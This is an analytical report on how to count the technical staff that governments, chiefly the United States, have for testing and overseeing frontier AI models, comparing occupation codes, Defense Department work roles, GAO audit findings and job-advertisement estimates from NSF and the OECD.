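# Measuring whether governments have enough technical staff to oversee frontier AI

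## Why occupation codes do not show who can oversee frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several governments now test these models and supervise the companies that build them. The United Kingdom tests them through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American counterpart is CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre previously called CAISI and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. Despite their new names, both are AI safety institutes, meaning government bodies that test advanced models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

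Whether these bodies can do the job depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out the tasks it sets itself. Much of that ability rests on technical staff, the people who can build, test or analyse AI systems themselves, though sources define this group differently. Personnel records sort people by occupation code, the official category in which an employer files a job. In the United States, which has the most detailed workforce data, the federal government has no code for AI work or for overseeing AI, so the codes cannot identify these staff.

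Searching US federal personnel records by occupation code does not identify the machine-learning specialists hired to test companies' models. In September 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets human-resources policy for the federal civil service, told agencies to advertise jobs under titles that outsiders would recognise, but to keep the official titles in personnel files. *Job Titling Guidance in Alignment with Executive Order 14170* (Hinton, 2025) gives the example of an agency that advertises for an "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Engineer" and records the job as IT Specialist in series 2210, Information Technology Management. Cloud engineers and digital services designers have the same official title and series number. Another agency could record a similar specialist as a program analyst (series 0343), which also covers people who manage customer experience,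 or as a data scientist (1560) or a statistician.

### What overseeing frontier AI involves

The work is more varied than "testing models" suggests, and the skills differ a good deal from task to task.

| Task | What the person does | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and running evaluations | Writes tests for a capability or a behaviour, runs them on a model, judges what the scores mean | Machine-learning engineering, experimental design, statistics, knowledge of the field under test (biology, say, or computer security) |
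| Red-teaming | Attacks a model or its safeguards on purpose, to find failures before someone else does | Security testing, software engineering, practical knowledge of how models fail |
| Reading developers' safety documents | Checks whether a company's evidence supports its claim that a model is safe to release | Research-level understanding of machine learning, risk analysis |
| Investigating incidents | Reconstructs what a system did, and why, from logs and interviews | Digital forensics, software engineering, investigative practice |
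| Drafting standards | Turns test methods into requirements that companies can follow and auditors can check | Measurement science, technical writing, negotiation |
| Enforcing rules | Demands information, decides whether a developer broke a duty, defends the decision in court | Law and investigation, with technical colleagues close by |

Only part of overseeing frontier AI requires people who could train a model themselves. An enforcement lawyer doesn't need that skill, but does need a colleague who can tell a sound evaluation from a bad one. A count of technical staff therefore leaves out some of the people who do oversight.

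Counting by occupation code also tends to include a much larger group, the people who build AI tools for the government's own use, such as chatbots for benefit offices and image classifiers for border cameras. Some of them could move to oversight work, since the engineering overlaps. But an agency with fifty such people may have nobody who has tested a frontier model.

Official counts mostly combine staff who help government use AI with staff who oversee it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 20 of 23 civilian agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, including analyzing drone photographs and choosing specimens for planetary rovers. The hiring push for AI talent that the White House ordered in October 2023 covered both kinds of work. According to FedScoop, officials steered the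 hiring towards using AI in government, building regulatory capacity and strengthening research, and they reported more than 150 hires into AI positions. That total does not show how many went to regulatory work. The fast-track hiring authority also covered a wide range of jobs. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* lists IT specialists, computer scientists and engineers working on AI, plus management and program analysts in the middle grades.

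### How a job gets its code

People often confuse two American systems of occupation codes. Federal statistical agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which the Office of Management and Budget sets, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. As an employer, the government uses the federal occupational series, which gives every ordinary civil-service job a four-digit number for its type of work. The two systems are only loosely connected. The Office of Personnel Management's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the 2210 series notes that SOC codes help with statistical reporting but have no influence on how an agency classifies a job.

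A manager writes a description of a position, and a human-resources specialist, the "classifier", matches it to one of OPM's published standards. That match determines the position's official title, series number and pay level, as OPM's *Hiring is Hard* explains. If a job fits several series, the classifier considers which knowledge is "paramount", why the position exists, what the surrounding office does, and which series would attract the best applicants.

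Those questions can place a model evaluator in several different series. If the paramount knowledge is statistics and machine learning, the job belongs in a professional series such as data science or computer science, which requires formal education in the subject. If the agency set up the position to build and run testing software, 2210, an administrative series, fits. If the evaluator mainly advises a program office, 0343 is defensible. For jobs that span several professional series, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) has the agency choose the series based on the qualifications of whoever gets the job. Two people could therefore do identical work under different codes without anyone having made an error.

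None of this is a problem for setting pay and grades, which is what the system is for. The classifier scores a job on nine factors, of which the knowledge it requires usually weighs most, and converts the total into a grade on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. Hinton's 2024 guidance works through several AI jobs in this way. A data analyst (AI) in series 0343 scores 1,885 points and is graded GS-9. An IT specialist who designs and tests AI applications scores 2,790, for GS-12, and a data scientist scores 3,690, for GS-14. A legislator can learn almost nothing from these grades about how many of these people could find a dangerous capability in a new model.

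The codes also change slowly, partly because OPM consults widely before changing them. OPM's *Historical Record and Explanatory Material* traces the 2210 series back to a study that began in April 1999. OPM held more than 45 focus groups with over 500 employees, circulated a draft in July 2000, and issued the series in May 2001 to replace an outdated "computer specialist" series. Revisions followed in 2003, 2008, 2011, 2018 and 2026. Congress passed the law behind the new data science series in 2018, but agencies did not receive instructions to use the series until December 2021, as Edwards (2021) reported in *OPM Asks Agencies to Implement Classification, Qualification Standard for Data Science Jobs*. The codes used for federal statistics change just as slowly. The current SOC dates from 2018, and BLS plans for the next version to come into use in 2028.

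OPM's director, Kupor (2026), acknowledges in *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard* that IT skills often evolve "faster than traditional policy and classification cycles". The lag also appears in state governments. According to the New Jersey Civil Service Commission's *Allocation to Noncompetitive Division* (2026), when state officials wanted to create the title "AI Cloud Solutions Architect", they surveyed an association of state governments and found no state with AI job titles in its classification system.

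### What Congress asked for in 2020, and what it got

Congress saw the gap early. In the *AI in Government Act of 2020*, which became law on 27 December 2020, it gave OPM 18 months to do four things:

- identify the key skills and competencies for AI positions;
- establish an occupational series for AI work, or update an existing one;
- estimate the number of federal employees in AI positions, agency by agency;
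- forecast, two and five years ahead, how many such employees each agency would need.

If OPM had done all this by the middle of 2022, the United States would have had a rough official count of its AI staff before ChatGPT came out. But that count would not have separated overseers from other AI staff. The series requirement in the U.S. Code's *Update of Occupational Series for Artificial Intelligence* covers positions whose primary duties "relate to" AI, which includes both chatbot developers and frontier-model evaluators.

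OPM missed the deadline. It published lists of competencies in July 2023, but in December 2023 GAO found that it had not finished the series, the count or the forecast. By February 2024, OPM was telling reporters that it had finished the count and the forecast, but GAO had seen no documents to show it, according to *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who follows federal AI hiring, told Nextgov/FCW that the delays were "puzzling" and complained of a lack of transparency.

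OPM issued its main product, the classification guidance under Hinton's name, on 29 April 2024. It had surveyed agencies and supervisors to prepare the guidance, and found AI work in 29 occupational series. The three most common were those in the evaluator's case, 2210 (IT), 0343 (program analysis) and 1560 (data science). The others were in groups as different as human resources, accounting, biology and medicine. OPM concluded from this range that a single AI series would restrict agencies too much, and it declined to create one or revise an existing one.

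The reasoning is fair for hiring, since a health agency that wants an epidemiologist with machine-learning skills is better off hiring under a health series. But the decision removed the only label that would have made it possible to count such staff with a query, and the substitutes in the guidance are weak.

Under a test OPM offered agencies, a job counts as AI work if it meets OPM's definition, if the employee does the AI part regularly, if that part takes up a substantial share of the job (OPM suggests at least 25 percent of working time), and if the agency would need to hire for higher-level AI skills. Agencies may also add "(AI)" to an official title, as in "Data Scientist (AI)", but only for employees who spend most of their time on AI work. Someone who spends 30 percent of the week on it can pass the test but cannot have the suffix, which is optional even for full-time AI workers.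 Searching job titles for "(AI)" would therefore undercount AI workers by an unknown amount.

The definition causes more trouble for identifying oversight staff. Hinton's guidance describes AI work as "designing and developing systems" that use techniques such as machine learning. Read strictly, that excludes testing a model that a company built, even as a full-time job, and nearly every other task in the table of oversight tasks. OPM can't have meant it that strictly, because one of the guidance's fourteen example roles is an "AI Test and Evaluation Specialist", who checks that AI systems are robust, secure and trustworthy. That is the only example role that closely matches evaluating models. The others include an AI adoption specialist, a health scientist and an agricultural engineer who works with drones.

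GAO and OPM give different accounts of how much of the Act remains unmet. In May 2024, after the guidance came out, GAO accepted that OPM had made the estimate and the forecast, but kept its recommendation open because OPM had neither established nor updated a series. In its *Appendix* on audit recommendations, which dates from after December 2025, OPM says it has completed the corrective actions and is reporting them to GAO. The one-sentence entry names no series.

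The nearest thing to an updated series is the new standard for 2210, from April 2026. It lists AI among the emerging technologies that IT staff work with, but OPM explains in the accompanying questions and answers that such technologies "help illustrate work context" and do not decide the series. The official titles are IT Specialist, IT Cybersecurity Specialist, IT Program Manager and IT Project Manager, with none specific to AI. OPM also dropped the eleven specialty labels it used to prescribe for the series and left agencies to create their own. This makes counting across agencies harder, since agencies' own labels seldom match. GAO appears to have the stronger argument on the plain wording of the Act.

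The Defense Department has gone further than most by creating its own AI work roles, but GAO found that officials had not finished the steps needed to identify the department's AI workforce.

### The 2026 consolidation of series

OPM has begun to overhaul the whole system, starting with little-used series. On 24 April 2026 it proposed merging 115 of them into broader ones. *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (Hinton, 2026) gives six criteria for choosing them, including a headcount of 100 or fewer, obsolete skills, little recent hiring and overlap with another series. The list ranges from bartending, with no employees, to meatcutting, with 1,107. It includes none of the series that OPM named as main ones for AI work. One series relevant to this report, Workforce Research and Analysis, has 48 employees and would be merged into general social science.

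The memo also shows that headcounts can be unreliable even when nobody disputes the employees' occupation codes. OPM puts the number of affected employees at about 4,926, which Government Executive's *From bowling repairs to zoology, Trump admin consolidates job titles* (2026) rounded to 5,000. But the rows of OPM's list add up to roughly 8,500, and the 13 largest series alone exceed the official total. The white-collar rows come to about 4,900, so the official total may leave out the manual trades, which would be an easy mistake to make.

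Later phases could matter more for AI. OPM plans to redesign the framework around current technology and align it more closely with the SOC, and it expects to keep publishing new standards until September 2027. At the end of November 2026, it started the first cycle of a review that will eventually cover more than 600 series, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026). The review could still produce an AI series. However, OPM has fewer staff for this work than before. Of the employees who left in its recent staff cuts, 57 percent had at least 11 years of federal service, MeriTalk reported, citing a GAO study. In its budget appendix, OPM attributes delays in publishing federal payroll data to cuts in its data systems unit.

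### Ways around the codes

Researchers and agencies have developed three indirect ways to count technical staff. In the first, a manager or an analyst looks at the tasks each employee does and assigns a work role, which is a label added to the occupation code. In the second, analysts search job advertisements for skills and duties that indicate AI work. The third uses credentials, meaning degrees, certificates and the careers that people describe on online profiles. A workforce census is more direct because it asks each organisation to report its own staff, in principle without sampling. The counts are usually in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so two half-time evaluators count as one FTE.

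Some of these methods measure a stock, the number of people employed at a given moment, while others measure a flow, the number being hired or leaving over a period. A census gives a stock, and job advertisements track intended hiring, which is a flow. An agency that recruits 20 evaluators in a year and loses 25 may advertise many jobs even though its stock falls by five.

Each method also misses some AI workers and wrongly includes some other workers. Sensitivity is the share of AI workers that a method finds, and specificity is the share of other workers that it correctly leaves out. Specificity is especially important when the group being counted is small. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, 50 of whom can evaluate a frontier model, and uses a method with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. The method finds 45 of the 50 but also includes about 100 of the other 9,950,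 so roughly two in three names on the list are wrong.

Occupation codes are poor at both excluding irrelevant staff and finding relevant ones. Counting everyone in series 2210 would include thousands of help-desk staff and network administrators, but would miss the evaluators whose agencies classified them under data science or program analysis. Counting only titles that carry "(AI)" would exclude most of the irrelevant staff, but would miss everyone whose agency never added the suffix.

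## Counting by tasks and work roles

Two federal employees can do identical work under different occupation codes, so analysts who want to count AI staff sometimes set the codes aside and look at what people do. Done in full, the method has five steps:

1. Specialists list the tasks that AI work involves, along with the knowledge and skills each task requires.
2. People who already do the work check the list, usually by rating how much each item matters in their jobs.
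3. Officials group the tasks into work roles and give each role a code.
4. Managers or human-resources staff compare every position with the role descriptions and record the code that fits.
5. An analyst counts the codes.

A small group of experts can describe the tasks and define the roles, but coding the positions requires many managers to judge consistently. American agencies have had most of their trouble with the coding. Some counts do not include this step.

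### Counting whole occupations

The shortcut is to search official occupation descriptions for keywords that suggest AI work, then count everyone in the matching occupations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University settled on 54 US occupations. In 2018, 14 million people worked in them, about 9 percent of all American workers.

Far fewer people than that were working on AI. CSET's definition includes occupations that participate "or could participate" in developing AI products, so it counts many people who could work on AI but may not. It also includes non-technical jobs, because CSET reasons that an AI product needs managers as well as engineers. The biggest reason for the high total is probably that CSET counted everyone in each occupation. Census data show who is a software developer, but not who develops AI software. If 50,000 people in an occupation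 of one million work on AI, this method adds the full million to the total.

The broad definition suits CSET's purpose of informing education and training policy. A legislator deciding what colleges should teach may well want to know how many people could move into AI work. The definition also follows the government's classification, so researchers can apply it to other federal data. But most of the people it counts do no AI work, so it can't help anyone find the few who could evaluate a frontier model.

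### Exposure to AI is not skill in AI

Economists use similar task descriptions to calculate "AI exposure", which estimates how far AI could take over or assist with the tasks in a job. A high score doesn't mean that the person in the job knows how AI works or could judge whether a model is safe, though readers can easily mistake exposure scores for a count of AI skills.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, applied a published set of these scores to US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024. They calculated an agency's exposure, A, as an average across its occupations:

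A = Σ (w × a)

Here a is an occupation's exposure score, which stays fixed over time, and w is the share of the agency's staff in that occupation. Suppose an agency employs only budget analysts, with a score of 1.0, and field inspectors, with a score of 0.2. If half the staff are analysts, the agency's exposure is 0.6. If the agency replaces inspectors with analysts until 70 percent of the staff are analysts, its exposure rises to 0.76, even if its staff know no more about AI than before.

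Pieroni and Rossello Roig found that when an agency's exposure rose, its share of routine clerical, administrative and blue-collar jobs tended to fall. In their baseline estimate, a rise of 0.1 in exposure went with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the routine share. Their title includes the word "adoption", but they state that they did not measure whether agencies use AI. Their results describe how the mix of federal jobs is changing, and ranking agencies by exposure would not show which of them can oversee AI developers.

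### OPM's competencies and its survey

OPM started from the skills that AI work requires. Technical and human-resources experts drew up its July 2023 list of 43 general competencies and 14 technical ones, according to Government Executive's *OPM announces survey to analyze AI in government jobs*. A competency is something a worker needs to know or be able to do. The general ones apply to many jobs outside AI, so the technical ones are the main way to tell AI specialists from other capable employees.

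In February 2024, OPM sent a job-analysis survey to check the list against the experience of people doing AI work. The recipients included staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, chief information officers, chief data officers and other technical experts. OPM invited anyone it had missed to join by email. It planned to turn the results into a "competency model", a common standard for hiring, assessing, training and promoting AI staff.

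Asking practitioners is a sensible way to find out what a job requires but a poor way to count the people who do it, because OPM would have needed a list of AI workers to draw a representative sample of them. Volunteers and chief information officers may also describe the work differently from an engineer who spends the day running tests.

A competency model doesn't produce a headcount by itself either. Someone has to assess employees against it, or label their positions, before an analyst can search for them. The Defense Department has tried to label positions.

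### The Defense Department's "hidden" AI workforce

In *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, written before the Department of Defense had any AI work roles, Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) set out to show that the department already employed more AI talent than its leaders realised. The team, from CSET and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, interviewed 31 people, including 12 from the Army, nine from the Air Force and one from the Space Force. They found some of them through referrals from earlier interviewees. They used the interviews, job advertisements and earlier CSET research to pick 12 occupation codes likely to contain AI talent, then counted the civilians in those occupations.

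The total for 2020 was about 157,000, or roughly 20 percent of the department's 770,000 civilian employees. It had grown by 12 percent since 2016, compared with 8 percent for the civilian workforce as a whole, while the number of computer scientists had grown by 29 percent. Gehlhaus and colleagues concluded that the department's main problem was failing to identify and use the talent it had. All the interviewees who were asked about this agreed.

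The headcount only weakly supports that conclusion. The 12 codes include contracting, purchasing, mechanical engineering and program analysis, as well as computer science. Gehlhaus and colleagues counted many engineers as "AI-adjacent", meaning they could do AI work after a little more training. They acknowledge that they cannot say how many people in these occupations have AI expertise. The interviewees' agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, since they knew their organisations, but the researchers had suggested the idea to them, and people recruited by referral may share a point of view.

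The study's account of how the armed services looked for AI staff is more useful. They often did it by asking around. The Navy tracked graduates with operations research degrees, the closest it could get to tracking an AI qualification. The Army used software to search résumés, position descriptions, personnel files and code repositories for keywords, and identified a "data workforce" of about 27,000 soldiers and civilians. In the Marine Corps, which relies on the Navy for most of its research, interviewees could identify only two civilian research scientists with AI expertise. These figures are not comparable, so they could not be added up to get a total for the department.

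### A work role for testing AI

In September 2022, the department added five AI work roles to its Cyber Workforce Framework, along with roles in data and software engineering. The framework lists more than 70 work roles in seven groups. According to the *Cyber Workforce Framework* from the CIO of the Department of War, as the department is now called, each role has a three-digit code, a definition, and a list of tasks, knowledge and skills. A computer scientist and an operations researcher who both test AI can therefore have the same role code.

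The department followed the early steps of the method fairly closely. According to GAO, subject experts drafted the roles, officials from 14 defence organisations discussed them in eight focus groups, and the department ran two follow-up surveys. An advisory group reviewed the result, and the board in charge of the framework approved it. Of the five roles, the AI/Machine Learning Specialist (623) builds AI applications, and the AI Test and Evaluation Specialist (672) tests them. The other three cover AI risk and ethics (733), the adoption of AI (753) and leadership of AI innovation (902).

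Role 672, the US defence department's "AI Test & Evaluation Specialist", is the closest official American label to "frontier model evaluator". OPM's 2024 guidance uses the same title for an example role, but gives it no code and describes it in much less detail. The DoD Cyber Exchange page for role 672 lists 24 core tasks, which overlap much more with some kinds of oversight work than with others.

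| Oversight task | Nearest match in role 672 | What the role leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and running evaluations | Writing test plans, choosing measures of risk, testing hypotheses statistically | Looking for dangerous capabilities |
| Red-teaming | Testing AI tools against adversarial attacks in realistic conditions | Little; this is the best match |
| Reading developers' safety documents | Building "assurance cases", which set out the evidence that a system is fit for use | Judging a case that a company has made for its own model |
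| Investigating incidents | Submitting failure modes and after-action reports (an additional task) | Reconstructing events from logs and interviews |
| Drafting standards | Knowing existing test and safety standards | Writing new ones |
| Enforcing rules | Knowing the laws and policies on AI | Demanding information and proving a breach |

The two jobs differ most in what the tester looks for. A defence tester mostly checks whether a system meets "defined specifications and requirements", for instance whether target-recognition software is as accurate as the contract demands. Someone evaluating a frontier model often has to look for capabilities nobody specified, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Both jobs need statistics, machine learning and some skill at making systems fail, so a good tester in work role 672 could probably learn the other job. But a count of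 672s would mostly include people who test the military's own systems.

### How far the coding has got

No such count is public. In December 2023, more than a year after the roles entered the framework, GAO reported that the department still could not identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department's data systems could already accept the codes, but officials had not finished loading them. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, had not assigned the remaining steps to other offices or set a timetable. The department also had not worked out what qualifications each role required.

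The department's own research showed why it needed the codes. When its AI centre interviewed 16 defence organisations in 2021, 11 gave the lack of a definition as a reason for having no AI workforce strategy. The centre also surveyed 110 civilians who said they did AI work, and 93 replied. About a quarter were operations researchers, and the rest included computer scientists, IT specialists and meteorologists. GAO warned against generalising from so small a group, but a search for AI staff by occupation would probably miss the meteorologists.

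Part of the delay came from waiting for OPM. CDAO officials told GAO that they wanted OPM to finish its work first so that the two definitions would match, and they planned to align theirs with the AI occupational series that OPM had decided not to create. GAO thought the department could proceed with its own steps in the meantime, which seems right because the role codes don't depend on the occupation codes. The department only partly agreed with GAO's recommendations and complained that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series. GAO rejected this and noted that the department had not explained how GAO had confused the two.

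The department made firmer promises in an August 2024 plan. It said it would code the AI roles by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, though it needed more money to do everything GAO had asked. GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025. It lists its recommendations on responsibility and on a timetable as open. It considers a third, on making the department's personnel plans consistent with its strategy, partly addressed.

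On its *DoW Digital Workforce* page, the CDAO says it aims to code 50 percent of the "Total Force" during 2025, but does not explain whether that means everyone in the department or only people with data and AI duties. The two groups differ enormously in size, so outsiders cannot check whether the CDAO met the target.

The best recent figure comes from *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a set of slides by an official in the chief information officer's workforce directorate. In June 2026, the department put its cyber workforce at about 175,000 military and civilian personnel, 8 percent of them in data and AI roles. That is roughly 14,000 people, less than a tenth of the 157,000 civilians Gehlhaus and colleagues counted by occupation, even though the newer figure includes the military.

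Even 14,000 is a loose upper limit on the number of AI specialists. The 11 roles in the data and AI group include data analyst, data steward and data officer, and the slides give no breakdown by role. The number could also change, because the data and AI coding was still unfinished three months before the September deadline.

The armed services also have to reconcile the codes with their own categories. A January 2024 memo told them to match positions to the 11 roles, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Data and AI Workforce Roles*, a guide for Marines. But the Marine Corps has its own list of 14 data roles and seven AI roles, including a "Test and Evaluation Engineer", and was still working out how to match its military specialties to the department's roles. Each conversion from one list to another can put someone in the wrong category.

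A code also describes a position, and the person in it may not have the skills the role requires. The department checks those skills through a separate program, which distinguishes "foundational" qualifications, gained through education, training or certificates, from "residential" ones, earned by showing on the job that one can do the work. Staff in data and AI roles have until 15 February 2028 to meet the foundational standard, according to Isnor's slides from March 2026. Reporting on their residential qualifications starts in the round that runs from October 2028 to January 2029. Until then, the department's qualification reports will not show how many of the staff coded as AI testers have demonstrated that they can test AI.

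### What happened when agencies coded cybersecurity jobs

Gehlhaus, who later advised the CDAO, still thinks coding positions by work role is worth the effort. In a commentary for Federal News Network, she pointed out that official data showed only 700 data scientists among 2.2 million federal employees in February 2024, because most people who work with data are in other occupations. She urged agencies to code data and AI roles as they had coded cybersecurity roles.

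Cybersecurity is a close precedent. The Defense Department based its framework on one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for cybersecurity, and a 2015 law required agencies across the government to code their IT and cybersecurity positions in much the same way. No comparable law covered the AI roles.

OPM issued the coding structure for cybersecurity positions five months after the legal deadline, and the instructions for using it four months late. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2018) attributes the delays to OPM's work with NIST to align the structure and instructions. The Department of Homeland Security, which was subject to a separate, earlier law, told Congress in August 2017 that it had coded 95 percent of its cybersecurity positions. GAO put the figure at 79 percent, according to PubKGroup, a publisher that covers government contracting.

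GAO then audited 24 agencies for *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2019). It first checked positions in the 2210 series. These are all IT jobs by definition, so almost none should have the code "000", which means that a position involves no IT or cybersecurity work. Together, 22 of the 24 agencies had given that code to 15,779 IT positions, about 19 percent of the total. The share at those agencies ranged from 5 to 86 percent, MeriTalk reported. At the Department of Veterans Affairs it was nearly half of some 6,600 positions, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. Six agencies had also not finished coding their vacant positions, which the law required them to do by April 2018.

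If all those positions did involve IT work, the coding correctly identified about 81 percent of them as IT positions. That is the easiest part of the coding, and choosing the right role for someone is harder. To test the role codes, GAO compared them with the position descriptions for a random sample of IT positions at six agencies. It concluded that mismatched codes were making the data less reliable for planning, and traced the problems partly to mistakes and partly to agencies that had not finished checking their codes.

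AI roles will be harder to audit. GAO could spot the "000" errors by comparing the codes with an occupational series, but there is no AI series. If managers wrongly gave the AI tester's code to one in every thousand of the Defense Department's 175,000 cyber personnel, they would add 175 people to what is probably a small group. An auditor would have to read position descriptions or interview staff to find these errors.

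Agencies can fix these errors, given time and pressure. GAO made 28 recommendations to the 22 agencies, which had carried out all of them by March 2026. But accurate codes did not give the government a reliable total. In September 2025, ten years after the law, GAO found that most civilian agencies still lacked good information on the size and cost of their cyber workforce, including contractors. It asked the White House's cyber director to fix the gaps in the data, but six months later the director's office had implemented none of GAO's four recommendations.

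OPM had meanwhile tried to make the coded data useful across the government. It launched a public dashboard of the cyber workforce in April 2023, and that September it added a version to help agencies compare themselves with others and plan their hiring. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that five of six randomly chosen agencies did not use the dashboard, including three that had never used it. The sixth, the General Services Administration, used only the public version. OPM did not use the dashboard for its own planning.

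Some of the reasons were mundane. Justice Department officials asked for access twice and got no reply. In April 2025, about two-thirds of eligible agencies had no properly designated employee to manage the dashboard. In August 2025, the dashboard still showed data from September 2024. OPM officials maintained that it was serving its purpose. GAO recommended that OPM find out who uses the dashboard and what it costs, and then improve it or shut it down. OPM partly agreed.

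Agencies still used the codes themselves. Treasury officials said they preferred their internal system because its data were more current and could be filtered by cyber role. The General Services Administration also had its own report that included the codes. Role coding may therefore work reasonably well for a manager who knows the staff and can correct mistakes, even though the government-wide data remain poor.

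People outside government get much less information. For security reasons, OPM's public dashboard shows percentages and averages, such as the average age and pay of federal cyber workers, but not headcounts. The underlying data also omit the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies. Officials could likewise cite security to withhold the size of a small team that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so an agency might have an accurate count of its evaluators that outside researchers never see.

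## Counting from job advertisements

Job advertisements offer a way round coding every position by work role, because an agency that wants AI skills usually lists them when it recruits. To turn this flow of intended hires into a stock of employees, analysts work out what share of the advertisements for each occupation mention an AI skill, then apply that share to everyone in the occupation:

N = Σ E × (a / A)

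Here E is the number of employees in an occupation, A is the number of advertisements for it, and a is the number of those advertisements that mention an AI skill. The sum over all occupations, N, is the estimated number of AI workers. If an agency has 500 computer scientists and 10 percent of its advertisements for computer scientists mention machine learning, the method counts 50 of them as AI workers but doesn't identify which 50.

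This is much tighter than counting whole occupations, which would add all 500. But it relies on a strong assumption, that the people already in an occupation resemble the people agencies are now trying to hire. The assumption fails if demand for AI skills has grown, because the share of recent advertisements that mention AI is then higher than the share of existing staff who work on it. It also fails if AI workers change jobs more often than their colleagues. Suppose 100 of an occupation's 1,000 employees work on AI, and each year 20 percent of them leave, but only 10 percent of the others do. To replace them, the agency advertises 20 AI jobs and 90 other jobs. AI jobs make up 18 percent of its advertisements, so the formula gives about 180 AI workers, nearly twice the real number.

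### The National Science Foundation's estimate

The most detailed use of this method on a government is in a 2024 report by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research and science education. Congress had asked the NSF whether the country needed a scholarship program for future government AI staff, so the NSF had to estimate how many such staff there already were.

NSF combined OPM's civilian headcounts for March 2023 with about 800,000 advertisements that ran on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, from January 2022 to mid-October 2023. It counted an advertisement as an AI advertisement if the text contained at least one of 22 terms, such as "machine learning", "computer vision" or "large language model". If a job was open to several occupational series, NSF split the advertisement equally among them.

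The table gives results for the eight series that NSF presented as most relevant to AI. The advertisement shares are NSF's estimates divided by its headcounts. The last two columns show the results after adding data terms to the search, and then software terms as well.

| Occupational series | Employees | Share of advertisements with an AI term | Estimated AI staff | With data terms | With data and software terms |
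|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT management (2210) | 93,377 | 1.4% | 1,287 | 4,175 | 15,760 |
| Computer science (1550) | 9,957 | 10.8% | 1,072 | 1,753 | 7,989 |
| Program analysis (0343) | 88,348 | 0.3% | 291 | 3,355 | 3,840 |
| Miscellaneous administration (0301) | 106,770 | 0.3% | 280 | 1,506 | 1,915 |
| Statistics (1530) | 3,626 | 7.1% | 256 | 634 | 672 |
| Mathematical statistics (1529) | 1,590 | 11.9% | 190 | 367 | 410 |
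| Data science (1560) | 322 | 46% | 148 | 319 | 320 |
| General mathematics and statistics (1501) | 149 | 12.8% | 19 | 70 | 74 |
| All civilian series | 2,191,361 | 0.3% | 7,434 | 28,595 | 62,734 |

Data science advertisements were by far the most likely to contain an AI term, but the series accounts for only 148 of the estimated 7,434 civilian AI staff, or about 2 percent. Counting only federal data scientists would therefore miss nearly all AI staff. IT management has almost nine times as many as data science, even though only about one in 70 of its advertisements contained an AI term. More than half of the estimated staff, around 3,900 people, belong to series outside the eight in the table, which fits OPM's finding that AI work is spread over 29 series.

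It is also odd that fewer than half of the advertisements for data scientists contained an AI term. Perhaps many federal data scientists do conventional statistics, or perhaps the advertisements were vague; the figures fit either explanation.

NSF then added 3,010 people in the military and the intelligence agencies, for a total of 10,444. It had no advertisements for these jobs, so it scaled down the civilian AI share using the ratio of military to civilian staff in the Defense Department's cyber workforce. That ratio left out the Army, which lacked vetted data, and the size of the intelligence workforce (160,000) came from an interviewee. Nearly 30 percent of the total is therefore extrapolated from civilian jobs. NSF describes the results as approximations, and its projections of future hiring start from a range of 10,444 to 16,809.

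### How much depends on the word list

Adding data terms such as "data analyst" and "data steward" almost quadruples the total, from 10,444 to 41,012. Also adding software terms brings it to 88,131, more than eight times the original. The civilian and military figures for the data search add up to 39,308, so the published 41,012 may be wrong. NSF treats the larger totals as a "digital workforce" that could contribute to AI work, perhaps after training.

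Much of the increase comes from job titles. The software terms raise the count in the computer science series from 1,753 to 7,989, or 80 percent of everyone in it, probably because they include "computer scientist". The data terms include "data scientist" and capture all but three of the 322 people in the data science series. With these terms, the method comes close to counting whole occupations again. In program analysis, the data terms raise the count from 291 to 3,355, and probably few of the extra 3,000 people could test an AI model.

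The total of 10,444 is the most useful of the three for judging oversight, but like other official counts it does not separate people who oversee AI from people who build it. Of the 22 search terms, only "responsible AI", "trustworthy AI" and "explainable AI" have much to do with oversight, and none refers to testing or red-teaming. An analyst could search for advertisements that contain both an AI term and a word such as "evaluation", but there would not be many, since NSF found only about 1,000 federal AI advertisements a year.

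The formula is unstable when there are few advertisements. In a series with 10,000 employees and 50 advertisements, each matching advertisement adds 200 people to the estimate. For a group as small as frontier-model evaluators, reading the advertisements one by one would be better than attempting a headcount.

### The same method across whole economies

NSF modelled its approach on work for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, Green and Lamby (2023) estimated the share of workers with the statistics, computer science and machine-learning skills to develop and maintain AI systems. They calculated the share of online vacancies in each occupation that asked for AI skills, then weighted these shares by employment figures from official labour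 force surveys. In 2019, such workers made up a little over 0.3 percent of employment on average.

ITIF's *US ranks 10th among OECD countries in share of employees* (2023) puts the US share at 0.37 percent, tenth among 24 countries, while NSF quotes 0.36 percent from the same study, by Green and Lamby. Both figures are far below CSET's 9 percent because Green and Lamby tried to count only jobs in which AI skills are central.

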